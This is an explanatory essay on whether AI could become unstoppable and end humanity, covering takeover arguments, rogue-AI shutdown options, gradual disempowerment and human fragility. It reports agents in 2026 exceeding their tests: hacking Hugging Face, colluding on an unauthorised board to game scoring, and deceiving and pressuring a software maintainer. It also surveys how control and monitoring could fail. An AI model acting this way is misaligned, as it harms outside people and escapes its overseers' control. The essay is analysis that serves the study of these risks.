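The weakest step in the argument is from a hidden server room to a force that can beat the world's armies. Weapons factories need materials, workers or robots, and a lot of electricity, all of which are much easier to notice than a program. Karnofsky also assumes that AI systems around the world would coordinate, including most of the ones people were using for defence. If half of all the systems stayed loyal, humanity would have hundreds of millions of copies on its side too. He accepts that a balance of power between AI systems is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories, but he thinks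 it fails if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to join forces.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to equating an AI system's capability with its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A highly capable system with no access to money, machinery or authority has very little power. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, and they think safety efforts should concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power. People can also use AI to strengthen their own defences.

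Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between intelligence and resources, but they don't find it entirely reassuring. A model that can only write text may still have great influence if people or programs act on what it writes. A fairly limited system can become important if companies use it widely or put it in a critical role. Its access can also grow as operators extend its duties or as it obtains further help for itself.

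Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system cannot affect the world through intelligence alone. Their argument is most convincing for systems that can get access only when someone grants it. The three abilities (inventing things, spreading and persuading people) matter because they might let a system gain access nobody meant to grant. Organisations also have strong commercial reasons to grant access early. AISI found that people were increasingly entrusting AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

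### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 let researchers see how much AI agents could do with access to other people's computers, and how quickly people would notice.

The first of these to end was an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July.

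METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. This bears on Karnofsky's assumption that copies would coordinate, because hundreds of agents did so without permission, although apparently to do well on a test rather than to harm people.

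AISI discovered the other incident during its own testing and describes it in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave them access to the live internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against or involving real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

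In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm. But one agent left accounts and materials for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked.

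Stopping the agents was easy because they were still running on AISI's own computers. AISI found that none had tried to break out of the sealed part of its systems or attack its infrastructure. The incident therefore shows that an ordinary shutdown works on agents that haven't moved elsewhere, but it doesn't show what would happen if an agent had copied itself to other computers.

Treating the agents' behaviour as an attempt to escape human control would also be wrong. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and nobody had told them not to deceive people online. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions had led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, though agents went beyond the exercise in other runs too.

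Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that the agents had only the internet access AISI gave them, and that ordinary human caution stopped the agents' most serious efforts. But AISI judged that in several cases success or failure had depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify correctly who or what was responsible. This can take a long time even for the company running the agents. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack. A government would find it harder if the agents belonged to someone else or were hiding their activity.

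### Emergency shutdown

If a system had spread around the world, people would have to consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses several that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and on its own. In its scenario, a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

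He left out measures that work only locally, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thought they would probably be better whenever people knew where the target was. Seizing the data centre would have much the same effect as cutting its power. The table includes these local measures for comparison.

| Measure | Likely effect | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to particular data centres, or seizing them | Stops what is running there, but not copies elsewhere | Loss of the sites' other services; other governments must act on their own territory |
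| Disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic | May slow the AI's spread and coordination, but doesn't remove it | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
| Disconnecting major internet hubs and undersea cables | Could disrupt most traffic, but never all of it | The same disruption, and a huge international operation |
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Might cripple power grids; effect on data centres very uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war |
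| Releasing other AI programs to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down | Unknown, though possibly more effective than the others | The new programs might also get out of control |

The internet has no central off switch. Vermeer thought the most manageable target for a shutdown might be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day if the root servers were turned off. An AI might not need the names, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

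Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic, but satellites and private lines would carry some of the rest. People would then have to find and delete every remaining copy of the AI without using the internet to coordinate the search.

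A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The strongest effects of each explosion cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimated that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A country using them would also have to space out the explosions, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

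Even then, the pulse might fail to disable the AI's hardware. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse about tenfold, and the construction of large data centres may protect them well. Power lines are more vulnerable, but people depend on them too. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could hurt humanity more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

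Vermeer considered two kinds of AI countermeasure. One would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other would search for the rogue AI and delete it. This second kind might run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI had only stolen computing power. But the countermeasure might need so much independence to succeed that people would find it difficult to control. He found these tools more promising than the other measures, but highly speculative.

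Vermeer concluded that existing tools might not stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, so countries should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a situation. Vermeer considered only what one country could do at short notice, so this doesn't establish that the AI would be prepotent. If every government cooperated, people could shut down power stations and data centres everywhere, leaving the AI without the electricity it needs to run. They would have to act before the AI secured its own power supply, and the shutdown itself might kill a great many people.

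### AI's dependence on human industry

The best reason to doubt that an AI would try to kill everyone is that it needs electricity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues, as the investor Elad Gil does, that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI too. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that one side can lose without the other winning.

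AI runs on specialised chips that AI Impacts estimates last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each stage. Many of the necessary skills aren't written down. Engineers learn them from each other through years of practice, and other organisations have found them difficult to copy. The power grid also needs people to run it and to make and install replacement parts.

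A very capable AI might learn to do all this itself. But AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of its skills without practising them, and that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice its hidden goals. It could instead force or persuade skilled workers to cooperate, but it would need many of them, in many countries.

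This gives a far-sighted AI a strong reason not to kill everyone suddenly while it still depends on them. It also gives people a slow way to shut it down, since they could refuse to supply new chips and wait for the old ones to fail. A reader of the AI Impacts article objected that it overstates the difficulties because it doesn't seriously consider how an AI might get around them. For example, a stockpile of spare chips could keep some data centres running for longer. An AI that no longer had customers would also need less computing power than the world uses today. These measures would give it more time to build new industries, but it would still need a way to do the physical work.

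To do without people completely, robots would have to take over at least the following work:

- running power stations and repairing the grid
- mining and refining metals, silicon and other raw materials
- building and maintaining chip factories, along with the specialised machines inside them
- transporting goods between all these places
- replacing failed equipment in data centres
- making and repairing the robots themselves.

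People still do much of this work in 2026. Robots weld car bodies, and automatic carriers move silicon wafers around chip factories, but technicians keep the robots working and engineers adjust the production machines. The most serious actions that AISI found in July all took place through software. *RepliBench* tests nothing beyond keeping a program running on a computer that somebody else built and maintains. Vermeer described an AI that could function without human maintainers, but only as an assumption of his scenario.

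This dependence doesn't protect people from an AI that lacks foresight. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to a system with long-term goals, and suggests that a system without them would have less reason to seize power. But Critch and Krueger's virus has no long-term goals, yet it kills the host whose cells it needs. A self-copying system could similarly destroy people and the industries that keep it running.

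For a system that does plan ahead, the argument is mainly a reason to wait. It would have to keep people alive until robots could do their work, but it might not have to develop those robots in secret. Companies already have reasons to automate mines, power stations and factories, so people might themselves fund the practice that AI Impacts expects them to notice.

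## How AI could become unstoppable without resisting

People can refuse to supply an AI system with chips, repairs and electricity only while they still do that work. As companies automate the work, people lose this option, even if no AI system tries to keep itself running. People could also become unable to stop AI because they depend on it, because anyone who gives it up alone loses to competitors, or because events move faster than people can decide.

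### Dependence

Dependence can build up in steps that each look reversible. A hospital might start by letting an AI system order its medicines while pharmacists check the orders. Once the system proves reliable, the hospital stops replacing pharmacists who retire. Wholesalers and drug factories automate too, until even a hospital with plenty of pharmacists would find no one at its suppliers to take an order. If the systems halted, patients would die, so doctors would oppose a shutdown even if the AI did nothing to prevent one.

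Critch and Krueger use the term "human enfeeblement" for people growing physically or mentally weaker because machines do things for them. They suggest tracking literacy, numeracy and attention span to catch it early. Skills could also disappear before machines have taken over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that companies and workers have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace soon.

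Kulveit and colleagues, who include Krueger, are mainly concerned that economies and governments could stop depending on people. This dependence has always given people influence over both. In the US, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70%. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and replaced the soldiers, people could still vote and shop, but governments and companies would have less reason to respond. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens.

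In the milder version of this "gradual disempowerment", people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable for them even as the economy booms. People might see little warning in their wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

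The figures on labour and spending are measurements, and the oil states are a real precedent. But as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen institutions that hardly need people, so the claim that such institutions would drift away from human interests is an extrapolation.

### Competition

Dependence would be harder to reverse if many people had to agree to reverse it, and Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis suggests that many would. According to the thesis, soon after someone finds a way for one person or organisation to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will have incentives to share control of that system or reproduce its abilities. Outsiders will want a say in how such an influential system is used, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also profit by selling copies, while rival researchers try to build their own.

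When AI systems have many owners, one who stops using them alone loses money and achieves little. Suppose one of ten freight companies goes back to human dispatchers and its prices rise by a fifth. Its customers move to the other nine, and automated systems end up directing almost as much freight as before. Countries face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence.

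In 2021, Critch used this pressure to explain how humanity could die out in a world with many powerful AI systems, without any one of them causing it. The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

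The cheap goods make the companies harder to stop. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts that judge companies by their benefit to consumers find no harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the facilities are everywhere, well defended and "intertwined with our basic needs". The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

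Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. In that version, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

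All the versions end in extinction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome depends little on who carries out which step. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system wouldn't be enough to prevent this, so he wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each system safer.

It is less clear why all these companies would harm their own shareholders. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners could compete just as hard and then use its profits to keep them fed. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the outcome of Critch's story. He also assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training and differ from what their owners want. Owners who didn't care about anyone else could also cause much of the harm.

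### Speed and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. In *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m., the company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total.

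The company had set the program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains how this created a loop in which selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. The volume figure also counted every resale. If fast-trading programs passed 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times, they added 10,000 to the volume, and the fund's program would sell another 900 even though no new buyer had appeared.

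The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the extracts in Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of leading shares, which had fallen nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

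Experts still disagree about the cause. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the regulators' account, including the head of the data firm Nanex, who called the fund's program a red herring. One study of trading records, summarised in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but didn't trigger it.

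Whatever caused the crash, the price collapsed before any committee could have met, so none of the programs had to resist being stopped. The pause worked because the exchange had installed it in advance and had authority over everyone trading E-Minis there. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can act faster than people can deliberate, but it is also an example of people stopping them. No one has comparable authority over all the world's AI systems, and a five-second pause wouldn't undo physical damage.

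Including a person in the process doesn't always help. Critch imagines two countries whose computers watch for an enemy attack. In one version the computers retaliate automatically. In the other, officials make the final decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the computers report an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions.

In Critch's fastest version of the production web, factories build other factories. Each one builds five more a day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. This is a thought experiment, and he takes no position on how fast such events could really happen.

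### A scenario that ends in starvation

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out a scenario in which nobody intends to kill humanity. They present it as a possibility that people can avoid, not as a forecast. The steps vary in how well evidence supports them:

1. **By 2026, language models handle most business correspondence in many industries.** Customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. Companies do use language models for this work, so the step exaggerates an existing trend.
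2. **From 2027, humanoid robots become common.** They do laundry, accounting and deliveries, and make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. Such robots exist, but their usefulness, price and date of arrival here are assumptions.
3. **By 2028 or 2029, people debate whether robots deserve rights, and some places grant them.** Many people already turn to AI for companionship, which makes the debate plausible. The legal rights are an assumption.
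4. **AI systems enter politics.** They start as advisers to politicians who all but promise to approve whatever they recommend, and in some countries they later hold office themselves. This is also an assumption.
5. **In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons.** They soon do nearly all valuable work, become the main consumers and outnumber human voters. This assumes both the earlier legal changes and robots that can replace people in almost every job.
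6. **Farmland gives way to solar panels and other infrastructure for machines.** Landowners already choose between crops and solar panels partly by price. The assumption is that nobody protects enough farmland to feed people.
7. **People protest but have no economic or political power.** Machines kill those who turn to violence, and within a few years of the worldwide abandonment of farming, most of the remaining humans starve. This follows if the earlier steps have happened and people have no other source of food.

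The machines use force only in the last step, after people have lost their power through purchases, laws and elections. The most questionable steps are the ones where governments give robots legal and political rights. People could refuse to grant those rights at any time before robots dominated the electorate. Without them, something else would have to cause the outcome, such as companies that own the robots and behave like Critch's production web.

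### When a choice becomes an impossibility

Competition alone can't make AI unstoppable under Critch and Krueger's definition, because if everyone agreed to stop, nobody would lose to a rival by stopping. For much of the production web story, humanity could still save itself by cooperating but fails to do so.

Critch and Krueger argue that a machine economy able to sustain itself and expand without people could be prepotent, because people would have nothing to offer in trade and so no influence over it. But people with no economic influence could still unplug undefended machines. The economy becomes unstoppable in the strict sense only if people also can't shut it down by force, or can't survive without it.

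Whether people can survive without AI depends on when they shut it down. Suppose a country has four months of food in storage and needs three years to restore farming without AI. Switching everything off today would cause a famine. But people could keep the AI systems running for those three years while they trained farmers and rebuilt equipment, then shut the systems down safely. Stopping would be slow and expensive, but still possible.

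People would lose that choice if the AI systems were going to make the land unusable in two years, because stopping the systems immediately would cause famine and waiting would ruin the land. They would also lose it if they could no longer restore farming, for example because nobody knew how and the systems no longer followed instructions to help.

The more people depend on AI systems, the longer it takes to replace them. Competition delays the start of that work, and the faster the systems operate, the sooner they do damage. If people take too long to cooperate, it can become physically impossible to replace the systems in time, even if everyone then agrees to do it. The last safe date to start could be hard to notice, because the systems might work just as well the day after it as the day before.

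### Whether people would act in time

People have cooperated on a similar scale before. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty banning the production of CFCs, chemicals then widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, a discovery Critch and Krueger date to 1973. The treaty shows that competing countries can give up a profitable technology. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, while replacing AI in an economy that ran on it would be much harder. The ozone damage was also slow enough to give countries 14 years to act.

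Human ownership of the machines is another safeguard. Owners can receive the profits without working and can tell companies to protect farmland. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would preserve human power through very rapid growth. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares human owners to England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The comparison is only partly discouraging, because the aristocrats kept their food supply. Ownership could protect people for a long time if courts kept enforcing it.

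Voting could also protect people who own nothing, since a government could tax AI companies and share the money. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The experience of oil states doesn't prove that such a government would ignore its citizens, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That is a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI provides most of the government's revenue.

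AI advisers that honestly served people could warn them before the last safe date, help rivals negotiate an agreement, and check that everyone was keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. Such systems would help most if people were failing to act because they didn't understand the danger. They would help less if people understood it but competition kept them from stopping alone, because an honest adviser might correctly tell each company that stopping by itself would ruin it and save nobody.

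### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 offer some evidence about whether a leading developer will slow down when its rivals might not. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its models' behaviour and its safeguards on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the move to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

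In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models a few hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. This was its second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the company said it wouldn't resume until it was confident that further safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

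These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI accepted what it called significant costs and delays without waiting for its rivals to do the same. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted technological progress. The pauses interrupted that progress, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace.

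Yet OpenAI acted only after its agents had caused trouble, and the training pause it announced in August lasted only two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to exchange information about AI threats, but Inc. Russia reports that Trump refused to "put on the brakes", citing America's substantial lead over China.

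OpenAI's new safeguards also show how hard it is to keep up with fast systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour may be fast enough for many incidents, but in the flash crash, less than 14 minutes passed between the start of the selling program and the automatic pause. Monitoring a model also increases the computing needed to run it by an estimated 20%, which a less careful competitor could avoid.

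The pauses provide much less evidence about dependence. OpenAI stopped developing new models but didn't withdraw the ones customers were already using, so no hospital or power company had to find out whether it could manage without them.

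## Whether most large changes to the Earth would be fatal to humans

If people lost the ability to stop a group of AI systems, they could go on living for as long as the planet stayed habitable. Critch and Krueger think that by default it probably wouldn't. Their human fragility argument has four steps:

1. Humans survive only while several physical conditions all hold.
2. Most of the states that the Earth could end up in break at least one of those conditions.
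3. A prepotent system would move the Earth into a new state, and people couldn't stop or reverse the change.
4. A prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would therefore probably move the Earth into a state that humans can't survive.

The third step is true by definition, and the conclusion applies only to systems that nobody tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger add that without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe on a global scale, it is hard to tell how dangerous a particular system is, or how much further safety work would reduce the danger.

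### What human bodies can stand

Researchers have studied the heat limit in detail because of global warming. People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Researchers therefore often use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, because evaporation cools the cloth much as it cools skin.

The best-known limit on the heat people can survive comes from Sherwood and Huber. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, they proposed that people can't survive six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. This limit is generous because it assumes an unclothed person of average size who sits still in the shade, is fully used to heat and has no trouble sweating.

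The first experimental test of the 35°C limit, *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), found that young, healthy adults doing light everyday tasks began to overheat at lower wet-bulb temperatures. In humid air at 36 to 40°C, their bodies could no longer shed heat as fast as they gained it once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 30.6°C. In hotter, drier air, this happened at even lower wet-bulb temperatures.

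Passing this point isn't immediately fatal. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (2025), Meade, O'Connor and colleagues kept 12 volunteers in hot, humid conditions for up to nine hours. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 33.7°C, the volunteers' core temperature rose continuously, and the researchers projected heat stroke within 10 hours. At about 30.9°C, it rose so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day.

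Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled death itself, which they defined as a core temperature of 43°C. They estimated the hottest air that women of two age groups could survive for six hours in the shade:

| Relative humidity | Young women: air temperature (wet-bulb) | Women over 65: air temperature (wet-bulb) |
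|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2°C (25.8°C) | 46.4°C (21.9°C) |
| 50% | 43.3°C (33.6°C) | 42.1°C (32.6°C) |
| 90% | 35.6°C (34.1°C) | 35.2°C (33.7°C) |

The older wet-bulb limit of 35°C is roughly right in very humid air but far too high in dry air, where the body can't produce enough sweat. Heat waves kill people well below any of the limits for humid air. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes deaths at wet-bulb temperatures under 28°C in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010.

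The other basic needs have limits too:

- **Oxygen** makes up about 21% of the air. The highest permanent towns lie a little above 5,000 metres, where each breath contains just over half as much oxygen as at sea level. If the world lost half its oxygen, living on the coast would be about as hard as living in those towns is now.
- **Carbon dioxide** makes up about 0.04% of outdoor air. At a few percent it causes headaches and breathlessness, and at around 10% people lose consciousness within minutes.
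- **Radiation** kills about half of untreated people at a dose of 4 to 5 sieverts received over a short time. Natural sources give the average person two or three thousandths of a sievert a year.
- **Water** is the most urgent need after air, and most people die after a few days without it.
- **Food** has to supply each person with roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, or more than 16 trillion for everyone alive.

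Food may be the tightest limit on humanity as a whole. Crops need certain temperatures, rainfall and soil, so they can fail in conditions that people could tolerate.

Humanity could survive heat that would kill an unprotected person. To end humanity, heat would have to become deadly almost everywhere, including in the mountains and near the poles, and people would have to be unable to cool their shelters. *Observational and model evidence* cites simulations in which 3 to 4°C of global warming occasionally brings wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C to regions such as the Persian Gulf and South Asia. That would be a disaster for those regions, but it wouldn't end humanity. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* notes that a single threshold can overstate the risk, because people already use technology to live in harsh climates.

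Critch and Krueger reply that humans survive in deadly places only with machines. A few thousand people in sealed, air-conditioned shelters might survive a ruined atmosphere, but only if their equipment kept working and the systems outside left them enough power and space.

### What machines can stand

Machines don't eat or breathe. Ordinary computer chips typically work between 0°C and about 70°C, and manufacturers sell versions for more extreme conditions. Rovers have operated for years on Mars, where the average temperature is around −60°C and the air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's. Some chips made for spacecraft still work after absorbing hundreds of times the radiation dose that would kill a person. Oxygen and water, which humans need, corrode many metals.

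An industry that builds machines is more delicate than a single rugged machine. Chip factories need extremely pure water and almost dust-free air, data centres need cooling, and solar panels need clear skies. AI systems that depended on such an industry would have a reason to avoid some of the changes that would kill humans, such as filling the sky with dust.

But this would protect humans only where the two sets of needs overlap. A factory can filter the air it uses and doesn't need the air outside to contain oxygen. An ordinary chip can also work in air at 50°C, although it would be harder to cool. According to the model in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, people doing minimal daily activity at 50°C or above can't keep a safe body temperature for six hours, whatever the humidity.

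### Why the number of limits matters

Each additional condition that humans need is another way for them to die out. Suppose there are ten such conditions, and an unstoppable system has a 10% chance of breaking each one. If the ten chances are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This supports Critch and Krueger's point that there are many routes to extinction, but the likelihood of extinction also depends on how risky each route is. If the chance were 1% for each condition, the total chance of extinction would be only about 10%.

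The risks to each condition also aren't independent. A system that monitors the oxygen supply will probably monitor the temperature too, and a careless system may ignore both. Suppose half of all possible systems protect all ten conditions perfectly, and the other half have a 20% chance of breaking each one. The average risk to each condition is still 10%, but the chance of breaking at least one is about 45%, instead of the 65% it would be if the risks were independent.

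Critch and Krueger point out that many changes would eventually break some condition that humans need to survive if they continued. If machines used up 1% of the remaining oxygen every year, half would be gone in about 70 years. This applies only to changes that keep going the same way, and some would stop sooner because the machines ran out of ore or finished what they were building.

### A random planet and a changed Earth

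The argument's most questionable claim is that "most" future states are deadly. Critch and Krueger support it by saying that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. They are right about planets, since an unprotected person would die quickly on every planet in the solar system except Earth.

Even if humans couldn't survive on most possible planets, they might survive most large changes to the Earth. An AI system would start with today's Earth, which has a breathable atmosphere and an enormous amount of oxygen and water. Similarly, most renovations leave a house standing, even though most ways of piling up its bricks don't make a house.

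The claim that "most" large changes to the Earth would be fatal to humans has no meaning without a way to count the possible changes. Humans could survive almost none of the average temperatures between absolute zero and the surface temperature of the Sun if all of them count equally, but could survive most or all of them if only those within a few degrees of today's count. The argument therefore needs a probability distribution, which states how likely each outcome is and can't be derived from human physiology.

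Humans have already transformed the Earth once on the scale considered here. Over the past 10,000 years, they have cleared forests, dammed rivers and altered the air, and their numbers have grown from a few million to more than eight billion. A change of that size therefore doesn't have to be fatal. Unlike AI systems, though, the people making these changes needed food and air themselves, and they usually noticed when either ran short.

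The effect of humans on other species is a better guide to what could happen if AI systems transformed the Earth without caring whether humans survived. People have wiped out many species unintentionally, often by taking over their land, though most species still exist. Even this comparison may be too hopeful, because wild animals need much the same air, water and temperatures as people do. When people protect these things for themselves, they also protect them for animals, but AI systems might not need them.

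The human fragility argument does not have to rely on random planets if three things are true of the systems people would actually build and lose control of. Their changes to the Earth must be large compared with what humans can tolerate, the changes must continue, and nothing must keep the Earth near the conditions humans need. Critch and Krueger likewise treat the systems people might build as a distribution, which shifts with the effort humanity puts into safety.

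Trained AI systems should be far more likely to keep the Earth habitable than systems picked at random. Developers reward systems for doing what people ask, and companies can't sell many systems that harm their customers. Someone who trains a system to run farms, for example, will penalise it for ruining the soil.

How likely AI systems are to keep the Earth habitable depends on what they learn. Suppose a company trains a system to run steelworks and scores it on output, cost and the readings from official air monitors. The system might learn to keep the air clean or only to keep the readings low, and either would earn the same score. The difference would matter once people could no longer correct the system. The score probably wouldn't include oxygen levels, because no steelworks has ever threatened the world's supply. Thousands of systems could also each stay within their own pollution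 limits while their combined emissions became deadly.

### Whether machines' needs would set the direction

Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who works on AI safety, give a reason to expect deadly changes that doesn't assume the changes are random. They argue that a self-sustaining machine economy would gradually push the environment toward what machines need, even if its makers had given it good goals. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material the machines are made of.

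Will Petillo breaks the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit:

1. No system can sense, predict and control all its effects on the world.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it didn't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some parts will come to promote growth more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
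5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. The growth-promoting parts and goals gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines eventually destroy all life as a side effect, whatever their original goals were.

Selection can happen without any part of a system having goals. Suppose a machine economy uses two designs of refinery, and one produces more metal per unit of energy because it releases its waste into the nearest river. If the planning software copies the more efficient design, dirty refineries will become more common, even though nobody decided to ruin the rivers.

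Petillo compares the process to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some escape and kill their host. A very intelligent system might control its parts better than an immune system does, but it would have a vast number of them, and those that promote growth might make the whole system better at maintaining itself. Petillo argues only that the argument is plausible and takes no position on whether it is correct, but he reports that some people working on it claim to have a proof.

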